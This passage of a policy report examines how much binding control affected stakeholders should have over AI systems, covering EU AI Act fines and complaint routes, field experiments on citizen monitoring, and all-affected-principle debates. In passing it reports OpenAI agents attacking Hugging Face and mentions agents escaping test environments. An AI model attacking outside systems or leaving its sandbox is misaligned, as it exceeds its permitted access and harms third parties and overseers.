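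Now suppose that skipping a month of safety tests would earn this developer €100 million.

| Overall chance of the maximum fine | Expected penalty, €600 million cap | Expected penalty, $1 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €30 million | $50,000 |
| 10% | €60 million | $100,000 |
| 20% | €120 million | $200,000 |
| 100% | €600 million | $1 million |

Under the European cap, the violation is no longer profitable once the overall chance of a fine passes about 17 percent (100 ÷ 600). Under the lower cap, it is profitable even if the developer is certain to be fined. More inspectors could therefore make the European fine effective, but could not make a single $1 million penalty effective.

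The table makes the European rule look stronger than it is, because regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. If the typical fine were a tenth of the cap, a 10 percent chance of being fined would mean an expected fine of only €6 million. Losing access to the market can be a stronger threat. If the developer earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, it would lose about €96 million in sales for each week off the market, and six weeks would cost nearly as much as the largest possible fine. OpenAI's quick response in Italy is consistent with this reasoning.

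High fines can also make violations harder to detect. The Commission learned of OpenAI's break-in partly from OpenAI, and a developer that expects a large fine has a reason not to report a violation. If the chance of detection fell from 50 to 10 percent as a result, the expected penalty in the example would fall from €60 million to €12 million. Lower fines for companies that report themselves would help. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of a developer's commitments and of the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, but it does not mention self-reporting.

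The calculation assumes that a developer deliberately weighs the costs. OpenAI says it did not know for days that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A fine cannot deter conduct that nobody at the company has noticed, but it can give the company a reason to pay for better monitoring beforehand.

### Whether stakeholders share the regulator's power

The Commission acts on behalf of the public, but the people a model affects have few ways to make the Commission act. The act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024), lets anyone complain to the authority that supervises an AI system. The authority must take complaints into account, which this report counts as consultation.

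The complaint right is narrower for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of those models' developers. Companies that build products on a model can report its developer through a separate route, described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). If such a complaint leads to proceedings, the company may comment before the Commission closes them. So a start-up that builds a tutoring app on a model has a formal right to complain that the developer neglected a systemic risk, but the pupils who use the app have no such right.

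People who work with a developer can also report concerns through an anonymous whistleblower tool. The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can alert the Commission by simple majority, which allows the Commission to request information, test a model or demand measures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. Neither a whistleblower report nor a panel alert obliges the Commission to order anything.

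Affected people can do little more through the courts. A developer can ask the Court of Justice to review its fine, but anyone else challenging a Commission decision must usually show that it concerns them directly and individually. People affected in the same way as millions of others rarely pass that test. Complainants have stronger rights under European data protection law. A person who complains to a data protection authority can take it to court if it fails to deal with the complaint or gives no news within three months. ChatGPT's users in Italy could therefore take their regulator to court over a neglected complaint, a right that people affected by a systemic risk lack under the AI Act.

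Staffing limits what the Commission can do. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office has more than 140 employees, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). If the unit divided its staff equally among the 30 or so developers that received an August request, each developer would get between one and two people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within Europe of the pace and resources of enforcement.

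A regulator can also come to share the outlook of the industry it oversees, which political scientists call capture. Nobody has shown that this has happened at the AI Office, but two features of its work make it more likely. It prefers private technical talks, in which its staff hear regularly from developers and seldom from anyone else. It also promotes the technology it regulates. Its new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, will support work on innovation and adoption as well as on testing models. The talks are still useful, because the office needs developers' knowledge to write sensible demands.

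Many of the people in this report's earlier cases must wait even longer, because legislators have postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants, until December 2027. National authorities will enforce most of these rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the rules already in effect. If the Commission decides that more talks with OpenAI and Anthropic are enough, those groups can protest, but they have no procedure for making it open a case.

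## What experiments on participation outside AI show

Few people have tested oversight of AI with randomized experiments, so the best evidence on whether it changes anything comes from other fields. Researchers who study village roads and rural clinics sometimes choose at random which places get an audit, a public meeting or a report card, then compare decisions there with decisions in the other places. That comparison is not possible when the European Commission decides whether to open a case against OpenAI, because nobody will see what would have happened if it had decided otherwise.

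### Voice and teeth

Many of these experiments test an idea that aid agencies took up in the early 2000s: if citizens learn how badly a service performs, they will press its staff to improve it. The World Bank spent about $85 billion on programs based on this approach, according to an estimate cited by Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*

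Jonathan Fox, who had earlier doubted that publicity alone leads to consequences, reviewed the results in *Social Accountability* (2015). Fox separated "tactical" programs, which give people information about a local service and expect them to act on it, from "strategic" programs, which help citizens act together and also strengthen the officials who can correct or punish bad performance. Fox calls this combination "voice plus teeth" and argues that it has a better record than information alone. An inspector or prosecutor may hold the binding control, while citizens supply facts and pressure.

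### Auditors and villagers on Indonesian roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) compared official audits with citizen participation in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Each village was about to use a grant of roughly $8,800 to surface a dirt road, and an elected local team bought the materials and hired the workers. To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, surveyed local prices and asked villagers what wages the project had paid. They estimated that, on average, about 24 percent of the spending villages reported was missing.

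A project normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Olken arranged for some randomly chosen villages to be told before construction began that their project was certain to be audited, and missing spending fell by about eight percentage points. In other villages, researchers handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where the project team accounted for its spending. Some of these villages also got anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent, and nearly all the newcomers were from outside the local elite. But missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

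Every village in the experiment already had a veto over further spending, because the grant came in three instalments and the team could not collect the next one until a village meeting had approved its accounts. However, a typical meeting drew only 30 to 50 people, most of them from the elite. Only 3 percent of meetings took a serious step such as demanding money back or replacing a supplier, which suggests that a veto is of little use when those who hold it are close to the people they oversee.

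The audits had limits too. Almost 20 percent of spending was still missing in the audited villages. Auditors found fault with 90 percent of the projects, but mostly for missing receipts and skipped procedures, which rarely prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so the main threat was embarrassment when the auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting. Elections added to the pressure, and Olken estimated that only about 6 percent of spending was missing in audited villages where the head faced re-election within two years.

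Some officials may also have switched to favours that the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Olken thinks nepotism is the more likely explanation, though the project heads may have trusted their relatives to work hard. He still estimated that the audits produced a net gain of about $245 per village, after subtracting the cost of the audit and the income that corrupt officials lost.

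The invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials. Unskilled wages made up only a fifth of the road budget, so total theft barely changed. Villagers do not seem to have known more about stolen wages than about stolen materials. If anything, their suspicions matched inflated prices for materials more closely. Olken's preferred explanation is that workers came to the meetings to defend their own pay, whereas better gravel would benefit the whole village, so each villager could leave it to others to demand it.

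The effect of the comment forms depended on who handed them out. Missing spending fell by about five to nine points when primary schools distributed them, though the result was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. It did not fall when neighbourhood heads distributed them. The forms from the heads came back more favourable even though more money was missing, which suggests that the heads, who were affiliated with the village government, steered them towards its supporters. An organisation can therefore get favourable answers by choosing whom to consult, even if it censors none of them.

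### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

The most encouraging results come from an experiment with 50 rural clinics in Uganda, reported in *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009). Local organisations gave villagers and health workers report cards on their clinic and held meetings where the two groups agreed on improvements. The villagers gained no formal authority over the staff. A year later, the villagers were monitoring the clinics more closely, more people were using them, and deaths of young children had fallen by about a third. According to VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?*, a follow-up study found that the benefits lasted at least four years.

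Raffler and her two co-authors repeated the program ten years later on a larger scale, keeping as close to the original as they could. They randomly assigned 187 clinics to take part or serve as a comparison, and followed 7,288 households. Village meetings had about 100 attendees on average. Clinic staff met separately, and then villagers and staff agreed on a "social contract" that listed what each would do. Facilitators returned every six months to check on progress.

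After 20 months, the quality of care had risen by 0.070 standard deviations and patients' satisfaction by 0.077. These effects are small, since 0.07 standard deviations would move a typical patient's care from the middle of the range to about the 53rd percentile. Drug supply was the one component that improved more substantially, with clinics in the program about six percentage points less likely to have run out of key drugs. The program had no detectable effect on clinic use or child deaths.

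The program also did not lead citizens to monitor or press the staff more than before, although that was its main purpose. Raffler and colleagues therefore think the staff responded directly to the program, perhaps because the report cards made them feel watched. The improvement in care was nearly twice as large where local health officials attended the meetings. Unlike patients, those officials can discipline health workers. This fits Fox's argument, but the officials chose which meetings to attend, so the clinics they visited may have differed in other ways.

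### Why similar health programs had different results

In *Can transparency and accountability programs improve health?* (2021), Arkedis, Creighton and colleagues report on a related program they ran in Indonesia and Tanzania, called Transparency for Development. In each country, 100 villages took part and another 100 served as a comparison. A facilitator met about 15 interested residents six times over three months, told them about problems with local care for mothers and newborns, and helped them plan a response. The residents received no money or authority. The program had no statistically significant effect on any of its main outcomes in either country.

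In 87 percent of the communities, participants said at the last meeting that they had completed at least one planned activity. Interviews suggested that participants in about 45 percent of communities had achieved their aim. A year and a half later, participants in only 35 percent could name a concrete improvement. Most had not tried to put pressure on health workers. Participants in nearly all the communities planned to inform or persuade their neighbours, while those in 36 percent planned to improve health workers' attitude or effort, or people's trust in them.

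Raffler and colleagues suggest that such programs do more where health is worse to begin with. They compared their results with those of similar trials:

| Trial and starting year | Deaths under age five per 1,000 births at the start | More citizen pressure? | More use of clinics? | Better care? | Fewer child deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | No | Not reported |
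| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A trial in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh also increased clinic use, but Raffler and colleagues give conflicting accounts of its effect on child deaths. In Sierra Leone, deaths fell without any measured rise in citizen pressure, possibly because the meetings persuaded more sick people to visit a clinic. The later Ugandan trial offers some further support, since child deaths fell in the areas where they had been most common.

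Five trials in four countries are not enough to establish the pattern. The first Ugandan trial was also much smaller than the second, and large effects found in small trials tend to shrink in repeat trials. Still, the two trials tested almost the same program in the same country, so a good result in one decade is weak evidence that the program will have the same result in the next.

### Watching forests and water

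Community monitoring has had more consistent benefits for shared natural resources. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, by Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, combined the results of coordinated trials in six countries. Researchers randomly assigned 400 communities to start monitoring and compared them with 347 others. The trials covered forests in Liberia, Peru and Uganda, groundwater in Brazil and Costa Rica, and surface water in China.

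The programs trained local monitors and paid them to report regularly for at least a year. Residents received the findings through flyers, posters or meetings, and in most places so did a body that managed the resource. Slough and colleagues found that monitoring modestly reduced use of the resources and left residents better informed and more satisfied. Purohit's research brief, which shares the paper's title, adds that the effects were largest where overuse was most severe. However, residents did not become consistently more willing to protect the resource, as their willingness rose in Liberia but fell in Peru.

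These programs may have had better results than the health programs for two reasons. They paid people to collect information, so they depended less on volunteers. In Liberia and Uganda, the main threat came from residents who cut too many trees, so a community could solve much of the problem by changing its own members' behaviour. Overseeing an AI company is harder because the overseers have to change the conduct of an organisation outside their community. The trials in Peru and China are closer comparisons, because outsiders were felling the trees in Peru and industry was among the polluters in China.

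In five of the six countries, at least 80 percent of the communities monitored their resource in every quarter. In Brazil, few did, and activity fell over the year. Purohit mentions equipment that did not work everywhere and local partners with a weak presence in the villages. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* points out that groundwater is difficult to monitor and measure. Residents need an instrument to know that a well is running low, whereas they can see a cleared patch of forest from a path. The paper also found less monitoring in communities where people had more trouble coordinating.

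### What happens to advice

There is less experimental evidence on consultation, because governments rarely choose at random whose advice to hear. For example, the Spanish study that found local authorities chose selectively among proposals was observational.

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate shows how much the share of proposals a government takes up can depend on how they are counted. In 2019 the government brought together 150 people chosen by lot to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. President Emmanuel Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. In June 2020 he accepted 146 of their 149 proposals, or 98 percent. In spring 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre counted only the proposals the government had taken up unchanged, which came to about 10 percent.

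Much of the gap comes from proposals that the government weakened. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours, which covers far fewer routes. This can be counted as a success or a failure, depending on one's view of the government. Members of the convention gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. None of these figures measures conflict uptake. Macron could also revoke his promise, because the members had no way to enforce it.

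### Control over budgets and seats on boards

Many Brazilian cities have used participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend part of the city's budget. *The Contingent Payoff of Transparency* (Atiku, Okoh and Olakotan, 2026), a review of 49 studies on transparency in health services, describes the residents' authority as binding or semi-binding. It covers two studies that followed Brazilian cities over time. Gonçalves found 5 to 10 percent lower infant and child mortality in cities that adopted participatory budgeting, and Touchton and Wampler found about 23 percent lower infant mortality. In a city where 40 of every 1,000 babies die, the first estimate would mean two to four fewer deaths per 1,000 and the second about nine.

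Cities that adopted participatory budgeting also spent somewhat more on health and sanitation, so it could plausibly have saved lives. But the cities chose to adopt it. Both studies allow for lasting differences between cities, such as wealth, but this does not rule out the possibility that a new mayor introduced participatory budgeting and would have improved the clinics without it. These results are therefore weaker evidence of causation than Olken's, though the reported benefits are larger.

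An abrupt change in German law provides better evidence on minority votes. Germany had required companies to reserve a third of their supervisory board seats for workers' representatives. In August 1994 it dropped this rule for newly founded stock corporations but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies founded shortly before the change with companies founded shortly after it. Worker seats had no detectable effect on wages or on the workers' share of the company's income. If anything, companies with worker representatives invested more.

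This is less surprising because workers' representatives with a third of the seats can be outvoted if the shareholders' representatives vote as a bloc. Supervisory boards also do not normally set ordinary workers' pay, which depends more on collective agreements and managers. The workers' representatives may have gained something else, such as early information about the company's plans. The study is a good reason not to assume that a minority of seats will change a particular decision, but it does not show that worker power is useless.

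### How well Fox's distinction holds up

Atiku and his co-authors tested a version of Fox's idea in their review. They sorted programs by whether these only published information, also gave citizens a channel for taking part, or tied the information to sanctions. Each group includes successes and failures:

| Type of program | Some effect | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Hospitals in the Chinese province of Hubei posted doctors' prescribing figures, and the use of injections fell by three to four percentage points | The Philippines published reference prices for drugs, but about 80 percent of the local purchasing units studied still paid more |
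| Citizen voice | Villagers and health workers in Malawi rated services together, and home visits to pregnant women rose by about 20 points | Public meetings with officials in Uganda raised awareness but did not measurably improve services |
| Official sanctions | China required hospitals to buy from the winners of national tenders, and those winners' prices typically fell by 50 to 90 percent | Tanzania set price ceilings for insured medicines, but for half of them the ceiling was above what pharmacies already charged |

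Atiku and colleagues conclude that information rarely improves health services unless citizens are empowered or enforcement is credible. They did not calculate an average effect because the programs were too different to combine. Their finding on information is convincing. In Hubei, for example, only 21.5 percent of the patients surveyed knew about the notice boards with the prescribing figures. The finding also resembles what happened with New York's hiring law.

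Their conclusion about voice is less secure. They treat a participatory program whose forum lacked authority or resources as having almost no voice, so its failure does not count against voice. They also class the Transparency for Development trial as information only, although its participants met repeatedly and carried out their own plans. Their table of voice programs omits the larger Ugandan trial, which was published in a journal only after they had finished their search. If both trials counted as voice programs, the record of such programs would look considerably worse.

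The evidence on sanctions has a different weakness, because most of it concerns buying medicines, where ordinary citizens played little or no part. A government that buys for a whole country can demand lower prices whether or not it publishes the tender, so the price cuts do not show how much transparency contributed.

The review also cannot tell whether voice and teeth work better together, as Fox argues. Its authors summarise their view in a formula, which they offer as a rough guide rather than a statistical result:

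impact = transparency × the larger of voice and teeth × local conditions

If voice has a strength of 0.3 and teeth 0.6, raising voice to 0.5 changes nothing in this formula, because teeth are still stronger. Fox would expect an improvement, since citizens can tell inspectors where to look and complain if the inspectors do nothing.

Olken's experiment comes closer to testing the combination, because 190 villages were certain to be audited and also had extra participation. In these villages, theft seemed to shift from wages towards materials more than elsewhere, but the difference was mostly too uncertain to interpret. Audits had a larger effect before elections, which is stronger support for Fox, since voters could punish what the auditors exposed. The first Ugandan trial is evidence against Fox, because villagers achieved a great deal with hardly any official sanctions. Overall, official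 enforcement has worked more reliably than citizen pressure, and the case for combining them is plausible but largely untested.

### Which results apply to AI

The experiments are most relevant to AI systems that a local agency uses on local people. The applicants scored by the invented city's welfare model all deal with the same department and could attend the same meeting, as the patients of a Ugandan clinic could. Users of a large language model are scattered across many countries and mostly do not know one another. Meetings in the first Ugandan trial drew about 150 people from areas with an average of 2,500 households, or roughly 6 percent of households if each person came from a different one. A developer with a billion users could not gather 6 percent of them and would have to rely on a sample, which can give good advice but cannot monitor the developer as neighbours monitor a clinic.

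Olken's auditors had to visit every village, and each visit protected one road, whereas an auditor who gets a developer to fix a central model can protect everyone who uses it. But the developer has much more money and legal help than a village road committee, and it can threaten to withdraw its product from a country. The Indonesian result is encouraging about audits in general, but it does not show that an audit with weak penalties would change a large company's conduct.

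Many harms from AI are also hard for the people affected to see. A rejected job applicant knows the outcome but usually not the score behind it, and can't tell from a single case whether the tool rejects women more often than men. In this respect, these harms are more like Brazil's groundwater than a felled forest. Someone whose benefits stop because of a false alarm has a strong reason to contest the decision, just as the Indonesian workers had reason to ask about their wages. But calculating error rates for every district would help thousands of people only a little each, so it is unlikely to happen unless someone is paid to do it.

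AI auditors also have no equivalent of a core sample from a road. Engineers can agree fairly well on how much gravel a road contains, but experts still disagree about how to measure a model's fairness or its tendency to deceive. The hiring of relatives on the audited roads also suggests that an AI developer may improve whatever the auditors measure and neglect the rest.

Trials of this kind could not show whether oversight prevents rare disasters. If 30 developers each had a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic failure each year, and better oversight halved that chance, the expected number of failures would fall from 0.3 a year to 0.15. Most years would pass without a failure in either case, so researchers would need decades of data, and the models would have changed completely by then. They could instead measure more frequent warning signs, such as agents leaving their test environments, but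 they would have to assume that fewer warning signs mean fewer disasters.

For common harms, governments could run the missing experiments on AI itself. New York's consumer protection agency could randomly choose which employers to tell that their hiring tools are certain to be inspected, as Olken did with the villages. Researchers could then send matched fictitious applications to those employers and to a comparison group. That would show whether the prospect of an inspection changes who gets an interview, which the city can't learn from the bias audits that employers choose to publish.

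## How much binding control stakeholders should have

Experiments can show whether an overseer with authority reduces harm, but not whether the people affected by an AI system have a right to that authority. The argument that they do has four steps:

1. People have a claim to a say in decisions that seriously affect them.
2. Some decisions about AI systems seriously affect people outside the organisation that makes them.
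3. Information and consultation do not secure that say when the organisation's interests conflict with theirs.
4. The organisation therefore owes them some binding control.

The conclusion leaves open how much control there should be and who should exercise it. *The Right to AI* goes further by defending a "power right" to help shape the objectives, data practices and risk thresholds of AI systems, which is broader than a right to have a single decision explained or corrected.

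### Who has a claim to a say

The argument starts from a version of the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray report in *The All-Affected Principle* that Dahl called this very likely the best general principle of inclusion, but immediately pointed out its awkward consequences. For example, it suggests that people who pay more tax should have more say over taxes. Dahl also quoted a Latin American friend who half-seriously wanted a vote in American elections because they mattered so much to his country.

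The political theorist Robert Goodin accepts consequences of this kind. In 2007 he argued that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. His later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, explains that voting by territory once made sense because neighbours affected one another often, deeply and in many ways, while distant people rarely did. Now that distant people affect one another too, Goodin wants a higher tier of government in which they can vote together. It would decide only matters that cross borders, and no majority could override private rights.

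Critics reply that being affected by a decision often doesn't give people a right to vote on it. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, uses Robert Nozick's example of four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice affects all of them, but none should have a vote on it. Organisations have similar freedoms. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more than its students and faculty combined, and if those applicants could all vote on admissions, Harvard would probably have to admit them. Stilz thinks that decision-makers must consider the interests of the people they affect and respect limits such as laws against discrimination, but that they don't always have to share the decision with those people.

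In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini argues that the fact that a decision affects people matters more to how it should be made than to who should make it. Who should decide depends on the purpose of the activity and on local circumstances. A university might reasonably let a whole department choose a new lecturer, or leave the choice to a small committee with outside experts.

If everyone affected by a decision has an equal vote, the few with the most at stake can easily lose, and a global AI product makes this problem worse. A language model with a billion users also affects people who never use it, such as workers whose employers replace them with it. Stilz describes a similar case in which factories in Peru pollute Bolivia. If 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians all voted for their own country's interests, Peru would win with 75 percent of the vote. An international commission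 might protect the Bolivians better, even without giving them a vote, if it let them present their case and appeal its decisions.

Votes could instead be weighted by how much each person has at stake, an option that Angell and Huseby examine in *The All Affected Principle*. In Stilz's case, each Bolivian would need more than three times a Peruvian's voting weight for Bolivia to win. But somebody would have to measure the stakes, and Goodin warns that people would exaggerate theirs to get more votes. Goodin defends equal votes on the grounds that a body with many responsibilities affects different people most on different issues, so their stakes roughly balance over time. This defence is weaker for a body that deals only with AI.

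In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Mark Warren bases people's claim to inclusion in a decision on their essential interests in self-development and self-determination. This excludes trivial effects, though Stilz objects that marrying the person one loves is also an essential interest. The all-affected principle is more convincing in a modest role that Fung and Gray describe, as a "tripwire". If a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate whether they should have some, but it does not automatically entitle each of them to a vote.

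### A chatbot's tone and a benefit cut-off

Many decisions about AI would not set off this tripwire. Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger moral case for giving up power when a decision harms or benefits other people, when those people can't reasonably avoid the effects, and when the effects are large enough to justify a democratic process. The ratings below are judgements based on these criteria.

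| Decision | Who bears the effects | Can they avoid them? | Case for binding control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot adopts a more formal tone | Its users, slightly | Usually, by changing a setting or product | Very weak |
| A companion chatbot changes its personality | Users who depend on it, perhaps severely | Only at an emotional cost | Moderate |
| A city lets a model stop welfare payments | Recipients, who may lose their income | No, since there is only one welfare department | Strong |
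| A developer lowers its safety standard for releases | Potentially everyone | No | Strong |

Himmelreich (2022) doubts that AI creates a special need for democracy. In *Against Democratizing AI*, he opposes calls for more people to take a direct part in more decisions about AI, partly because these calls "rest on weak grounds". He argues that democratic participation takes time and money, so it needs a justification, such as the presence of coercion. In his view, AI systems are coercive only where the institutions that use them, like courts, were coercive already.

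Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, reply that hospitals, banks and courts now rely so heavily on AI that people in modern societies cannot opt out of it. This is a good reason for society to have rules on AI, but a weaker reason to give stakeholders a veto over each product. Himmelreich's point about coercion also does not undermine the welfare recipients' claim, which rests on the department's control over their income. They would have the same claim if a caseworker stopped their payments without using software.

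The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Himmelreich supports a deliberative approach to governing AI, and Maas and Moreno Inglés want representative groups, rather than everyone, to take part. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues note in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025) that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means.

### When elected government or advice is enough

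Even people with a strong claim may not need a new body to represent them. Himmelreich argues that broader participation would duplicate existing institutions. A legislature can ban a system, and its members have a mandate from voters that a panel of volunteers lacks. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, favours democratic control of AI but still regards states as the main way to exercise it, because they can enforce laws and have clear links between voters and representatives. New decision-making bodies are also expensive, so Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants to limit their number.

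Ovadya and colleagues argue that government action is crucial but insufficient, because developers have more relevant knowledge than legislators and can act faster, the risks cross borders, and some governments are undemocratic.

Elected government satisfies stakeholders' claim to control only if it can influence the relevant decision in time. Amsterdam's city council learned of the welfare model after officials had spent years developing it, and California's SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a release. People abroad can't vote for either government. These gaps are reasons both to strengthen public authority and to create stakeholder bodies, and the better remedy depends on the gap. For example, a council that hears about projects too late mainly needs earlier notice.

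Advice may also be enough when both sides want the same thing, as they largely did at the Pittsburgh food charity. Maas and Moreno Inglés object that cooperation gives people no guarantee. They compare a developer that chooses to consult people with a benevolent dictator, whose subjects live well only as long as the dictator wishes. Political philosophers call such dependence on another's will domination. By this reasoning, participants are still subject to arbitrary power if the developer can exclude or ignore them at any time, even if it never has.

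The domination argument shows why somebody outside the developer needs enforceable authority, but a court or regulator could hold that authority instead of the stakeholders, provided the people affected can make that body act. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, likewise stress the public's ability to contest decisions collectively. The case for giving stakeholders a binding share is therefore strongest when a decision is serious and hard for them to avoid, the organisation gains from ignoring them, and no public body can realistically step in.

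### Practical objections

**Expertise.** Most people can't judge how to train a model. Ovadya and colleagues agree that non-experts should not make technical decisions, but many choices about AI are mainly about values. An engineer can estimate that a higher threshold would spare 300 honest applicants an investigation and miss 40 cases of fraud, but engineering expertise isn't enough to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Citizens' assemblies have dealt with similarly complex problems after hearing from experts.

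**Delay.** A company can't assemble a panel while an attack is under way, but it can agree on emergency rules with a panel beforehand and let the panel review how it used them. Slow deliberation is less of a problem for decisions planned months ahead, such as a major release. Valentini notes in discussing university appointments that more inclusive procedures can end in stalemate. A panel therefore also needs a rule for what happens if it can't agree.

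A group that mobilises its supporters can dominate an open vote. Choosing the members of a deliberative body by lot makes this harder, but a company or campaign group can still influence what the members hear. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that experts can capture such a body unless competing experts also give evidence. Ovadya and colleagues include resistance to manipulation among their tests of a good process.

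A panel chosen by lottery can easily miss a small group. If a model harms 5 percent of residents, a random panel of 12 has a 54 percent chance of including none of them (0.95¹²). With 100 members the chance falls below 1 percent, but only about five members would be affected residents, and the others could outvote them. Organisers can reserve seats for the people most at risk, or require their consent on the points that affect them most.

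**Vetoes as bargaining chips.** Suppose a delay costs a department €20,000 a week and a stakeholder group can hold up its new software for ten weeks. The group could demand almost anything that costs less than €200,000, including favours unrelated to the software. However, one reason to grant a veto is to offset weak bargaining power. Fung and Gray describe the philosopher Thomas Christiano's argument that people with more at stake usually have less bargaining power, since a poor worker needs a job more than the employer needs that worker. To discourage abuse, the rules could require the group to give a reason related to the system's effects and to publish any deal it makes.

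### Conditions for handing over power

Ovadya and colleagues accept that giving power to a bad process can do harm. Before an organisation moves up their scale from L0 to L5, they want it to consider three sets of conditions:

- Process quality covers whether participants represent the population, understand the issue and deliberate properly. Their decision must also be specific enough to carry out, and outsiders must be able to check the process.
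- Delegation covers whether the organisation has built the process into its operations, committed itself to the result and found a legal or technical way to bind itself.
- Trust covers whether the public knows about the process, is willing to take part and accepts it as legitimate. Outside watchdogs must also be able to hold the organisation to its promise.

Organisers can record their answers on a "Democratic System Card", which ends with a judgement about the highest level of power the process can be trusted with. A panel might be trusted to choose a chatbot's default tone but not to set safety standards.

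A separate Levels Decision Tool helps people judge how much power stakeholders should have over a particular decision. Its questions cover factors such as legitimacy, speed and resources, and each answer can favour a higher level of power, a lower one or either. For the threshold in the invented city's welfare model, the effects on the public, the value of local knowledge and any lack of oversight favour a higher level. An emergency or a clear existing law would favour a lower one. The need for a quick decision can favour either, because a standing process may be able to act on a fixed schedule. The tool produces no score, so two people could give the same answers and still recommend different levels.

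The tool is more useful to an organisation willing to share power than to people trying to obtain it. Some of its questions are about the organisation's own advantage, such as whether legitimacy matters to it or whether being the first to share power would bring publicity. A company with loyal customers and weak critics might find little reason to give up control, even though the people it harms would have the same claim to a share of it as anyone else.

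The company also controls several of the conditions. It can withhold information from a panel or decline to commit to the result, then cite these failings as proof that the panel isn't ready. A law could prevent this by setting a date for the transfer of control and having an independent party assess whether the process is ready.

### Participation that the law requires

Maas and Moreno Inglés want "participation teeth", legal arrangements that stop developers from deciding whether and how people take part. They criticise the EU's AI Act because its introductory text says only that developers should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant" and that deployers of high-risk systems "could" do so. They don't think a law can specify the right stakeholders for every system, since even hospitals in the same country work differently. They would instead require each project to include an independent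 party, trained in involving stakeholders, to suggest whom to include and check what the developers did with the stakeholders' views. Developers would have to disclose the input they received and how they used it, and participants could contest the result.

This would remove much of the developer's control over participation. But nobody would have binding control unless the independent party or a regulator could delay or block the system when a developer ignored a serious objection.

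### Refusing the system and refusing to take part

Maas and Moreno Inglés also say that real control would include the power to refuse a system before anyone builds it, a power that none of the 80 projects reviewed by Delgado and colleagues used. Gautam (2024) argues that participation is not democratic if it takes AI for granted, and defends resistance, refusal and alternatives without AI. Participatory design grew out of workers' demands in the 1970s for more control over new technology, and one of its principles was imagining different technological futures. People at a workshop on how a welfare model should explain its scores are not asked whether the city should hire more caseworkers instead of using the model.

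People who have no power to block a system can still decline to take part in consultation about it. This stops the organisation from presenting their attendance as approval, and it may delay a project that legally requires consultation. But they also lose their say in later choices, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did. Declining makes most sense when people mainly object to the system's existence and the organisation has ruled out stopping. People who mainly object to a variable or threshold may gain more by taking part, especially if they can publish their dissent.

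### Designs between advice and a full veto

At L2 on the scale, an organisation adopts a panel's decisions by default but keeps a limited veto. Suppose the residents' panel sets the welfare model's threshold at 85. The department can reject the decision within 30 days, but only if the decision is illegal, technically impossible or over an agreed budget. If the department does nothing, the new threshold takes effect. An independent reviewer checks any reason the department gives, so that it can't block decisions it dislikes by claiming they are impossible.

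A narrow scope makes binding control easier to accept, but the organisation may be able to get around the panel's decision. If the panel controls only the threshold, the department could retrain the model so that every score rises by 15 points. An application that used to score 72 would score 87, and just as many people would face investigation as before. It would be safer to give the panel authority over an outcome, such as the share of honest applicants whom the model wrongly flags. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective input should extend beyond data to the infrastructure, objectives and design choices behind an AI system. Examining all of these helps to find decisions that could undo the panel's own.

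Time limits reduce the harm from mistaken decisions. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a decision could bind an organisation for two years, or until a model passes a certain test. Bogiatzis-Gibbons similarly mentions deliberative bodies with a limited term or purpose. But the organisation might just wait for the limit to expire. The rules could prevent this by keeping the old decision in force until the panel makes a new one, much as German agreements on monitoring continue until something replaces them.

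A time limit doesn't help when a decision is irreversible, such as the decision to publish a model's weights. Any binding control over that decision has to be exercised before the weights are released.
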